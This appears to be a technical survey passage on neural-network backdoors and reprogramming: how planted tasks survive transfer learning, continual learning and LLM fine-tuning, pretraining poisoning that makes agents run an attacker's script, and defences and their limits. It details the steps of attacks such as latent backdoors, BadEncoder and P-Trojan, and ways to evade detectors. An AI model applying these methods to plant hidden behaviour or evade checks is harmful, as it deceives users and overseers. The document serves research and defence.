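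Nobody can yet predict reliably when reprogramming will work. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) links success to whether a single change to the input would lower the loss for many pictures. But Englert and Lazić point out that this measure, taken before reprogramming, did not correlate significantly with accuracy afterwards. Researchers still use the basic method for both attacks and ordinary transfer learning. *ReproMIA* (2026) defines it in much the same way, as training a change to the input while the model's weights stay frozen.

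### Reprogramming with queries alone

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed the need for the weights by estimating the gradients from how the model's scores changed when they made small random changes to the frame. They reprogrammed two commercial content filters from Clarifai, one that detects nudity and one that also detects gore and drugs, to recognise autism from maps of brain activity. Accuracy was 64% to 67%, compared with about 51% for always naming the larger group. Each attempt took 12,000 to 24,000 queries and cost $14 to $23.

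On the same brain data, query-only reprogramming of ResNet-50, a network they ran themselves, reached 70.3%, while fine-tuning it reached 52.9%. More access to a network doesn't necessarily help when there are only about 930 training examples. Their fine-tuning may also have been poor, since earlier methods designed for this task had reached 65% to 69%.

In October 2026, Cerreta and Costa described their attack as the first to need no access to the training data or the model's parameters. Tsai and colleagues had made such an attack six years earlier, with a filter for the same kind of images. Cerreta and Costa contributed a different kind of search and a second task that threatens privacy more directly.

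Their main target was FalconsAI, a deployed filter that labels images "normal" or "nsfw". They searched for a mask that would make the filter give one label to one group of faces and the other label to a second group. A mask is a fixed set of changes to the brightness, colour and shape of different regions of a picture. The evolutionary search tries many masks, keeps the ones that separate the groups best and varies them.

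In three runs, the masked filter separated black from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for gender and for whether a person was over 25. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on all three tasks. Combining each task's three masks in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 87% for ethnicity, 69% for gender and 68% for age.

Each search took about five hours and ten million queries, or up to 26 million in the worst case. Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own computer, where queries are free. Ten million queries would cost about $10,000 at the rate Tsai and colleagues paid, roughly one dollar per thousand, and a service might also limit the number of queries. The search also relies on a map of which parts of a picture most affect the filter's answer. The method Cerreta and Costa cite for making this map uses the model's gradients, so an outsider without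 access to them would have to estimate the map in some other way.

### How much the filter does

As with Elsayed and colleagues' frame, the mask is the same for every face, so it can't by itself reveal which group a person belongs to. The filter has to respond differently to the two groups, but it may be responding only to simple properties of the photograph, such as brightness and colour, which skin tone affects. The mask could shift both until lighter and darker faces fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold.

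Two of Cerreta and Costa's results fit this explanation. The attack was far better at ethnicity than at age or gender, which have less effect on overall brightness. Blurring or compressing the masked pictures also hardly changed the accuracy, so the useful signal must be coarse. One could test the explanation by trying to separate the same faces by average brightness alone. If that worked about as well as the filter, the attack would be weak evidence that the filter had learned anything about ethnicity. One could also run the filter on unmasked faces to see how well it already separates the groups.

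In an easier demonstration, Cerreta and Costa used a handwritten-digit classifier to tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy, using the label "4" for A and "8" for B. A handwritten A looks rather like a 4, and a B like an 8, so the classifier would probably have labelled many of the letters correctly without the mask, leaving the mask to correct only some mistakes.

Cerreta and Costa also suggest that the filter itself may be biased. In all 12 of their searches for ethnicity, the resulting mask led the filter to label white faces "nsfw" and black faces "normal". They propose that the filter's training data may have contained more white people in unsafe images, but acknowledge that the evidence isn't conclusive. A simpler explanation may be the formula that guides the search. As written, it rewards high "normal" scores for one group and high "nsfw" scores for the other. If they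 assigned the groups the same way in every run, the formula would have favoured that result whether or not the filter was biased.

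## How planted behaviour survives transfer learning

In transfer learning, a customer who keeps a supplier's early layers also keeps any planted behaviour that depends only on those layers, even if the customer's own data and training code are clean. One popular model can pass the behaviour to many others, and the supplier needs no access to them.

A planted task may survive transfer learning only in part. Suppose a customer takes the face counter, replaces its last layer and trains the new one to tell whether people in the lobby are sitting or standing. When the pixel is off, the encoder may still compute features that separate the four targeted people. But the new layer wasn't trained on pictures with the pixel off, so the attacker can't know in advance which label it will give each person. The attacker has to find out by testing the customer's model, or influence the customer's training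 so that it connects the planted features to a useful label.

### Road signs from one country to another

In 2017, Gu and colleagues ran an early test of whether a backdoor survives transfer learning. They took one of their backdoored networks, which sorted US road signs into three kinds, and adapted it as a customer might to recognise five kinds of Swedish sign. They kept the convolutional layers and trained three new final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The table shows the Swedish network's accuracy in per cent.

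| US network it was built on | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, trigger signal multiplied by 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, trigger signal multiplied by 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with only 2.5 for the network without a backdoor. In the US network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, and they still responded to it in the Swedish network. Because these neurons are inactive on clean pictures, the customer's training probably leaves the weights that lead out of them near their random starting values, so the trigger sends something like noise into the new layers.

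After transfer learning, the backdoor trigger still makes the network less accurate, but the attacker can't choose which wrong answer it gives. Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying the weights that feed the three groups of neurons that respond to the trigger. This also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which might lead a customer to reject the model.

### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way for an attacker to choose the answer even when the supplier's model has no label for it. They call this a latent backdoor, where "latent" means dormant. The attacker plants it on purpose, unlike the latent tasks found in untampered models.

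Suppose a supplier publishes a network that recognises celebrities and expects a company to adapt it to recognise employees. The supplier wants the adapted network to identify any face with a small coloured square in the corner as Dana, one of the employees. The published network can't have a "Dana" label, so the supplier ties the square to the representation of Dana's face in some layer $K_t$. Let $F^{K_t}(x)$ be that layer's output for a picture $x$, and let $A(x, \Delta)$ be the picture with the pattern $\Delta$ added. The attack has five steps.

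1. The supplier collects photographs of Dana and of other people, gives the network a temporary last layer with a label for Dana, and retrains it on these pictures.
2. Without changing the network, the supplier searches for the pattern that makes other faces look most like Dana's at layer $K_t$. The search minimises the squared difference $D$ between $F^{K_t}(A(x, \Delta))$ and $F^{K_t}(x_t)$, summed over the collected pictures $x$ and the pictures $x_t$ of Dana.
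3. The supplier then trains the network to bring the two even closer. The loss is $\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda D(F^{K_t}(A(x, \Delta)), \phi)$, where $\phi$ is Dana's average representation. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.
4. The supplier puts back the original last layer, so the network again has only celebrities as labels.
5. The supplier publishes it and advises customers to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers. This advice looks normal, since tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer.

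The company now adds Dana's photographs and trains the later layers to label them "Dana". By layer $K_t$, a stranger's face with the square has nearly the same representation as Dana's face, so it gets the same label. The later layers can't easily separate the two, however the company trains them.

The table shows the results of four tests in per cent. Success is the share of triggered pictures to which the customer's network assigned the chosen label.

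| Supplier's task and customer's task | Success, 3 to 50 photos of target | Success, one photo | Accuracy, backdoored | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 to digits 5–9 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| German to US road signs | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces to other people's faces | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Faces to irises | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The accuracy columns are for the attack with several photographs. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable with and without the backdoor, but it fell by 5.6 points in the face test. A customer would notice this drop only by comparing the model with a clean version. The attacker also has to compute the pattern for the target. With random patterns, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time on road signs.

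In these tests the attacker's photographs of the target came from the same collection as the customer's, which makes the attack easier. Yao and colleagues ran three more tests with photographs from elsewhere. With phone pictures of US stop signs, the attack worked 100% of the time. For iris identification, they cropped the target's eyes from five headshots found online, while the customer's network learned from 160 phone pictures of eight volunteers. That attack worked 90.8% of the time. For politicians, they used ten online headshots of the target against a network trained on frames from videos of members of Congress, and the attack worked 99.8% of the time. With a single photograph of the target, the three figures fell to 67%, 77% and 90%. The researchers seem to have added the trigger digitally, so the tests don't show that a printed sticker would work.

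An attacker can also plant backdoors for several targets and wait to see which one becomes useful. Yao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who prepares backdoors for several presidential candidates before an election. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three politicians and fell to 60% with nine.

Of four defences tested on the face network, only retraining more layers worked. A backdoor detector failed to recover the trigger, and pruning neurons or blurring the pictures reduced accuracy too much. The backdoor was in layer 14 of 16, and when the customer retrained any layer before that, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. But retraining more layers on the same small dataset made the network less accurate. The customer also doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, so the safe choice is to retrain everything, which needs the large dataset that transfer learning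 was supposed to make unnecessary.

The attacker also has a limited choice of layers. In all four tasks, the earliest layer that worked well was the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. Earlier layers have such large outputs that the search for matching representations often failed, though more data and computing power might overcome this.

### One poisoned encoder, many classifiers

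Large pretrained encoders suit this kind of attack very well, because many customers use them frozen. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted backdoors directly in such encoders. Their attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and trains a copy $f'$. For each class to be attacked, the attacker chooses a trigger $e$ and finds at least one reference picture $r$, such as a photograph of a truck. The training raises three similarities:

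- $s(f'(x \oplus e), f'(r))$, so that any picture $x$ with the trigger looks like the truck to the encoder
- $s(f'(r), f(r))$, so that the truck keeps its original representation and later classifiers still recognise it
- $s(f'(x), f(x))$, so that ordinary pictures keep theirs and customers see no loss of accuracy

The ordinary pictures need no labels, and they can come from a different source than the encoder's own training data. In one test, Jia and colleagues planted three triggers in one encoder, each aimed at a different future task. The triggers worked 93% of the time in a classifier of German road signs and 100% of the time in classifiers of house numbers and everyday objects. None of the three classifiers lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures. The attack also worked at least 98.9% of the time on classifiers built from an encoder released by Google and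 from CLIP.

The attack fails if the customer's classifier misclassifies the reference picture. Of three truck pictures, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the others gave 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three gave 99.2%, so an attacker can avoid the problem by using several reference pictures.

With CLIP, a customer can skip training and choose the label whose text description best matches the picture. The trigger still worked almost every time. This result is serious for everyday objects, since the backdoored classifier was right on 92.8% of clean pictures. It means little for house numbers, because even a classifier without the backdoor was right only 11.7% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits.

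The customers in Jia and colleagues' experiments never changed the encoder, so the experiments show how far one backdoor can spread, but not whether it would survive if a customer fine-tuned the encoder as well.

### Networks that keep learning

In continual learning, a developer trains one network on a series of tasks and may change weights throughout the network each time. Ordinary training on a new task tends to destroy what the network learned earlier. Continual-learning methods reduce this forgetting by penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or by mixing old or generated examples into the new training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025, USENIX Security) tested whether backdoors survive this process.

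The "Blind Task Backdoor" works through altered loss code. Its attacker, like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, cannot see the data or the training. But the developer runs the same code for every task, so the code can keep protecting the backdoor, which makes its survival through transfer learning not very surprising.

The "Latent Task Backdoor" is a harder test, because the attacker controls training for only one task and all later training is clean. The attacker measures how strongly the loss on that task depends on each part of the network, and plants the trigger mainly in the most important 2%. These parts tend to change little afterwards. In one network, the weights of 200 important neurons moved by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. When Guo and colleagues planted the trigger in random neurons instead, the attack started failing at the next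 task.

The tests covered six continual-learning methods, two networks and three series of image tasks. Two series split handwritten digits or small photographs into five tasks of two classes each, and the third had ten tasks that each shuffled the digits' pixels differently. Across all 36 combinations, the latent attack worked between 82% and 95% of the time. It usually lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four or five points, which a developer with a clean model for comparison could notice. In another test, adding a baseball player's name to a post about hockey made a text classifier that had learned ten tasks in turn label the post as baseball. This worked 93.4% of the time on average and 85% at the last task.

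Older backdoors weakened as the network learned more tasks. With one of the methods, three earlier attacks averaged 73% to 75% success over five tasks, compared with 90% and 92% for the two new ones. Guo and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture the network relied on. For a picture of a dog with a trigger in the corner, networks with the older backdoors shifted from relying on the trigger to relying on the dog's face between the second and fourth tasks.

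### Fine-tuning language models

Studies of language models appear to disagree about whether backdoors survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to train them out. Harmless fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training had little or no effect, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025). But in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors in small models can disappear quickly.

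Cui and colleagues planted triggers that make a model refuse to judge whether a film review is positive. They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, followed by programming and mathematics problems. The success rate of a trigger made of rare words fell in Llama 3.2 1B from 87% to 4% after the clean reviews and to 2% after the other tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 46% to 0%. Their own attack, P-Trojan, kept a success rate of 99% or 100% throughout in all three models they tested.

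P-Trojan picks trigger words that make the backdoor's gradient point in a similar direction to the clean task's. A step that lowers one loss then tends to lower the other, as with the face counter's two losses, so the user's own training strengthens the backdoor. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary trigger.

This can't be the full explanation. A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so clean training should have slightly strengthened the ordinary backdoor too, but its success rate in the smallest model fell from 100% to 70%. Cui and colleagues compare gradients at the output of the last layer, not gradients for the weights, and the gradients also change during training.

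Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into command-line assistants through clean fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant download and run the attacker's script when a request contained a file path with the name of the AI company Anthropic. The model with 4 billion parameters did this for 92.0% of these requests after the fine-tuning on examples and 92.7% after all three stages. Clean models never ran the script.

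A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts ran the script, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Success also depended heavily on the model's size and the trigger. The rate was 51.9% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a string of rare symbols, it was only 10.5% even in the largest model. The form of the poisoned text mattered even more. Documents that state the rule as a fact, such as a note about how a system works, produced the 92.7% rate, while documents that imitate conversations with an assistant produced a rate of 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but contains nothing that contradicts a rule the model learned as a fact.

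Planting a backdoor takes less poisoned data than making it last. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 documents added to the pretraining data were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this during pretraining, but Hu and colleagues, who used 2,500 documents, tested their model after all the later training stages and found that the rare-symbol trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. The comparison is rough because the two backdoors produce different behaviours.

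Fine-tuning can also switch a planted behaviour on. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that seem harmless until a user fine-tunes them on ordinary data, and then insert advertisements, refuse too many requests or become easier to jailbreak. While training the model, the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and rewards the bad behaviour only after that simulation. As with latent backdoors, the user unknowingly completes the attack, but here the attacker doesn't need to predict which class the user will add. The attack worked across different fine-tuning datasets, lengths and methods.

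### What decides survival

Freezing layers protects a backdoor best, but a backdoor can also survive when every weight can change. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning the same backdoored model on programming and mathematics. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Fine-tuning method | Backdoor success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights | 67 | 80.8 | 45.8 |
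| Update all weights, replay clean reviews | 100 | 87.8 | 46.2 |
| Freeze some of the weights | 100 | 95.0 | 9.8 |

The backdoor worked best when the model kept its skill at judging reviews, the task the attacker had tied it to. Training the model again on clean reviews, none of which contained the trigger, restored both the skill and the backdoor. Methods that protect a model's performance on old tasks also help Guo and colleagues' attack. A user who tries to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

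Training on a new task can erase a backdoor by changing the features it relies on, but the apparent difference between the tasks poorly predicts whether this will happen. P-Trojan survived fine-tuning on a very similar task, sorting reviews into five grades, and also survived fine-tuning on mathematics and programming when the user replayed reviews. The ordinary trigger disappeared from Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on clean examples of the same task it targeted. Survival depends on whether training changes the weights and features that connect the trigger to its answer. An attacker can choose stable weights and features, as Guo and colleagues did.

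Survival probably also depends on the kind of behaviour planted. Nearly all these experiments test a single wrong label or fixed response, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that adapts to the situation would last as well. A planted task like naming people in a lobby needs features that distinguish several faces and a code that links each face to a label. Small changes to the network that leave a single wrong label intact could disrupt that code.

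More retraining generally weakens a backdoor, but nobody yet knows how much is enough. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Every version of the backdoor initially worked nearly 100% of the time. They all weakened slowly, at rates that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread across the training batches. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A test soon after fine-tuning may therefore be a poor way to predict which backdoors will last.

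## Finding and removing a planted task

Because defenders usually know neither the trigger nor the task when they try to remove a planted task that has survived fine-tuning, they look for side effects that they expect planting to have. They developed most of their methods for backdoors that force a single wrong label, so the methods may fail on a planted task such as naming the people in a lobby. The methods also don't help with latent tasks, which involve no tampering.

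### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count among the field's foundational defences, assumes that a small change to any picture can force one particular label. The defender searches for such a change for each label $y^*$ in turn. An optimiser adjusts a pattern $p$, which has the shape of a picture, and a mask $w$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and set how far the pattern covers each pixel. The altered picture is

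$$x' = (1 - w) \odot x + w \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the search minimises

$$\ell_{NC} = \lVert w \rVert_1 + L(\theta(x'), y^*).$$

The first term adds up the mask's entries, so it is small when the pattern covers little of the picture. The second is small when the model $\theta$ gives altered pictures the label $y^*$. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print the first formula with $w$ and $1 - w$ swapped, which would reward large patterns.)

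As they point out, this amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern that fools a classifier. Any image classifier has such patches, and the method assumes that clean models need larger ones, which isn't always true. Reese and colleagues report that untampered models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted triggers. A small mask therefore reveals a weakness but doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

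The search also needs a single target label, and a second task may not have one. When the pattern for adding appears, the digit calculator outputs 10 for 73 and 13 for 58, so the results don't share a label. The face counter is less clear-cut. With the pixel off, it should give the "nobody" code to every picture that shows none of the four targets. A defender who tests it on strangers might therefore find that one pixel sends most pictures to the same label, without learning that the model can identify people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried Neural Cleanse only on a one-label backdoor, so it is unclear whether it would find the pixel.

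STRIP, a related method, checks pictures as they arrive. It blends each one with other pictures and measures the entropy of the model's answers. It assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the image, so if the answer stays the same across the blends, the picture probably carries a trigger. But the face counter's second answer depends on the faces, so blending in other faces could change it, much as it changes an ordinary head count.

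Natural triggers cause a different problem for Neural Cleanse, which searches for one pattern in a fixed position. A real object appears at many sizes and angles, so no single mask covers every view of it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov triggered one of their models with a toy placed in the scene, and Reese and colleagues describe triggers such as a red car or a person wearing glasses.

With text, the defender has to search over words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looks for the words $m$ that make a language model's output most malicious when they come before a prompt $x$:

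$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \mathrm{Maliciousness}(\mathcal{L}_\theta(m \oplus x))$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the language model and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. This score suits a backdoor that makes a model write harmful text. A translation model that hides a news topic in its choice of articles and prepositions would score close to zero, because its translations are harmless to read.

A search for one fixed phrase could miss triggers that take other forms. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks triggered by fine-tuning the model or by short strings scattered through a conversation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as the user's location or a formal tone.

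### Looking for unusual activations

SentiNet assumes that a backdoored model concentrates on the trigger. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of a picture that matter most for a label $y$:

$$\mathrm{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial c^y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k\Big)$$

Each $A^k$ is a grid of activations from the network's last pooling layer, $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, and $c^y$ is the logit for $y$. The inner sum measures how strongly the logit depends on each grid, and the outer sum adds up the grids, each weighted by its inner sum. ReLU sets negative values to zero. SentiNet then cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it into other pictures. If the network gives all of these pictures the same label, the region must be a trigger.

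This test works well for a classic backdoor. But the face counter needs both the face and the pixel to identify a person, so the map may highlight both. Pasting a region that includes the face into other images copies the person along with the trigger, while images pasted with only the pixel can get different labels.

Other detectors look for a group of training examples whose activations differ from the rest. They need many triggered examples, but the altered loss code leaves none in the dataset. The defender could train a second model on clean data for comparison, but using the same loss code would backdoor that model too.

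An attacker who supplies data leaves examples in the training set, but a detector designed to find a few odd examples under one label may not flag them as anomalies. In Salem and colleagues' largest attacks, the attacker's pictures made up nearly half of the training set and were spread across all the owner's labels.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained their attack to evade three defences, including Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, which lowered main-task accuracy by at most 0.9 points. They tested this with a backdoor that labels every triggered picture "hen", so the results don't show how well the face counter would evade the defences.

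### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Fine-Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, as it did in Gu and colleagues' road-sign network. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes the neurons that respond least and fine-tunes the rest.

A second task may partly fit this assumption. The features that distinguish the four targets could be active on any picture with faces, whether or not the pixel is off, so they would look useful on clean pictures. The neurons that detect the pixel would be inactive on clean pictures, and removing them might be enough to disable the switch. The features for naming people would remain in the encoder, where someone with access to the representation could still read them.

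Even the part of the network that detects the trigger may be hard to remove if the trigger occurs in ordinary text. A language model can already recognise a director's name, for example, so the neurons that detect it may also be active on ordinary text. Removing components that both tasks use can also damage the main task. Lasnier and colleagues found that disabling shared attention heads made their models worse at German.

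Fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor only if the further training overwrites it, which may not happen if the attacker designed the backdoor to last. The attacks that Guo, Kumar and Tourani built to survive continual learning also evaded SentiNet and the removal method I-BAU.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a planted task. An attacker can turn any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes its weights. This extreme case would be easy to notice, though, because a customer who tried to teach the network something new would see no progress.

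Another option is to train a new network, the student, to imitate the suspect one on clean data. Reese and colleagues describe a defence of this kind for pretrained image encoders, which is meant to pass on useful visual knowledge without the link between the trigger and its answer. In principle, it doesn't matter how many answers the planted task has, because the student isn't trained on the suspect network's responses to the trigger. This no longer holds if the trigger occurs naturally in the clean data.

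### Limiting each example's influence

Gradient shaping tries to keep a backdoor out during training. It assumes that the poisoned examples are rare, so the model can learn the backdoor only if each of them has an unusually large effect. The training code limits that effect by clipping each example's gradient $g$ to a maximum length $S$ and adding random noise:

$$g^{DP} = \mathrm{Clip}(g, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

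If $S$ is 10, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to 10 and one of length 4 stays as it is. (Training with differential privacy uses the same steps.)

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this method on an object recogniser with 1% poisoned training data. With $S = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, it stopped the attack but lowered the network's main-task accuracy from 69.1% to 66%.

The assumption fails when an attacker alters the loss code, because the altered code can add the second loss to every batch, so nearly every gradient helps train the planted task. It also fails for many attacks that plant a second task through data, because a task with many answers usually needs many examples. Si and colleagues' translation attack needed a far smaller share of the data than Salem and colleagues' image attacks, so it might be more vulnerable to defenses that rely on the assumption.

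Natural triggers are a problem for this method too. It can't distinguish a rare poisoned review from a rare honest one, so stronger limits also make it harder for the model to learn about unusual films.

### Checking the training computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the trigger or the number of answers. As a training program runs, it builds a computational graph, a record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. The altered code has to run triggered pictures through the network as well as ordinary ones, which adds operations to the graph.

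An expert builds the computational graph for clean training code, checks it and signs it. The developer publishes the signed graph with the code. Users then compare it with the graph from their own training run, and any difference is a warning. They have to compare the graphs at every training step, because the attack can work even if it alters only some batches. Counting the losses in the graph isn't enough, since the attacker's code can compute a loss without calling the usual function.

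The check would catch the face counter and the one-label backdoor in the same way. It assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss and that nobody has tampered with the reference graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way for the loss code to change the model without changing the graph. They built a prototype and showed how the graphs differ for one network, but did not report detection or false-alarm rates. A project that often changes its training code would need an expert to approve a new graph after each change.

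Comparing graphs does not detect poisoned data, because the unmodified code processes that data as usual and the graph still matches. A customer who downloads a finished model has no training run to check. In principle, a vendor could use cryptography to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. It must also cover the random numbers used in training, because one of their backdoors changes only those numbers.

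### Making small triggers harmless

Certified robustness can also block a backdoor without finding it. A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a given input. If the certificate covers changes to any one pixel, the face counter's trigger cannot work on that picture, no matter how many people the model has learned to identify.

Because the certificate covers only small changes, it doesn't rule out triggers such as a toy in the scene or a name in a review. An attacker may also alter the picture in a way that the certificate doesn't measure. In addition, some small changes should alter the answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a short line across the top of a handwritten 1 can make it a 7.

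Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar method that works with any finished model. The user runs the model on several randomly noised copies of the input and averages the answers. They proved that two inputs get nearly the same averaged answer if they are much closer together than the noise level $\sigma$. The method needs only a fixed number of queries for each input and does not depend on how the attacker built the model. But accuracy falls as $\sigma$ grows, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can choose a larger trigger.

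### Networks hidden behind a key

All these methods look for evidence of a backdoor or try to weaken it. A customer might want to go further and prove that a model contains no second task. Two lines of theory suggest that this is impossible in some cases, though they establish different results.

Guo, Wu and Weinberger hide one network inside another by using the same weights in a different order. Suppose a layer's weights, in the order (0.3, −1.2, 0.7), help to recognise objects. A secret key might rearrange them as (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), so that they help to read road signs. The key generates a different permutation for every layer.

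To train both networks, the attacker adds their losses:

$$L = L_{public}(h) + L_{secret}(h_\pi)$$

Here $h$ is the public network and $h_\pi$ is the secret network, which is $h$ after the permutation $\pi$. Each weight has one position in the public network and another in the secret one. The training code computes a gradient for each position, and the optimiser uses their sum. The two networks share every permuted weight but no features, because each weight plays unrelated roles in them.

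Guo and colleagues tested this with ResNet50, a common image network, on four tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Ten kinds of object | 100 kinds of object | House numbers | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| Two tasks, worst pairing | 94.00 | 75.15 | 97.74 | 97.25 |
| All four tasks | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |

Hiding three extra networks lowered performance by at most 0.6 points on any task. These networks used separate normalisation settings for each key, which an inspector could notice. With a type of normalisation that leaves no such clue, the drop for four tasks rose to between 0.7 and 3.3 points.

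Unlike in the planted tasks discussed so far, the public network here never performs the secret task on any input, so there is no trigger to find. An accomplice needs a copy of the weights as well as the key. This would suit a spy who wants to smuggle a company's secret model out inside a published one, but not someone who sees only the head counts from a lobby camera.

An inspector who suspects a particular secret task could look for a permutation of the network's weights that performs it with an average loss below some threshold. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no fast method solves every case unless P equals NP.

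The proof of one version of the theorem starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. The problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "A is true", "B is true" and "C is false". The aim is to set the variables so that exactly one condition in each clause holds.

They turn the puzzle into a tiny linear model with one weight per variable, +1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes an example, with an input of 1 for each variable the clause lists as true, −1 for each it lists as false, and 0 for the rest. The model's output is the number of conditions that hold minus the number that don't, which is −1 exactly when one holds and two fail. If every example has −1 as its target, a permutation of the weights gives zero loss exactly when it solves the puzzle. A permutation can't change how many weights are +1, so one has to check for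 a zero-loss permutation for each possible number of +1 weights.

The paper's theorem doesn't establish its conclusion that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which the proof builds from puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to check. The theorem still holds, but even the hardest cases may be easier than people thought in 2020. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a close relative of the puzzle used in the proof takes exponential time to solve in the worst case.

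Guo and colleagues found that reordering a network's weights can make it perform a second task well even when nobody has hidden that task in it. They trained one network to recognise 100 kinds of object and another to recognise ten, then used a standard matching algorithm to reorder the first network's weights to resemble the second's as closely as possible. The reordered network recognised the ten kinds of object 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for a network trained to hide that task.

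Finding a permutation that works fairly well can be easy, but it proves very little. An inspector who treated accuracy above 90% as evidence would accuse honest developers. A hidden network differs in that its permutation is generated by a key much shorter than the permutation itself. The inspector may have to guess this key, which is hopeless if it is long and random but might work if whoever hid the network chose a memorable password.

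### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues use cryptography to get a stronger result. They consider a classifier with two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. The attacker trains a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key, which lets them turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier. The inspector can only query the model in a black-box test, but can also read its weights in a white-box test.

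The first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier works normally. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer.

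An inspector without the secret key can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

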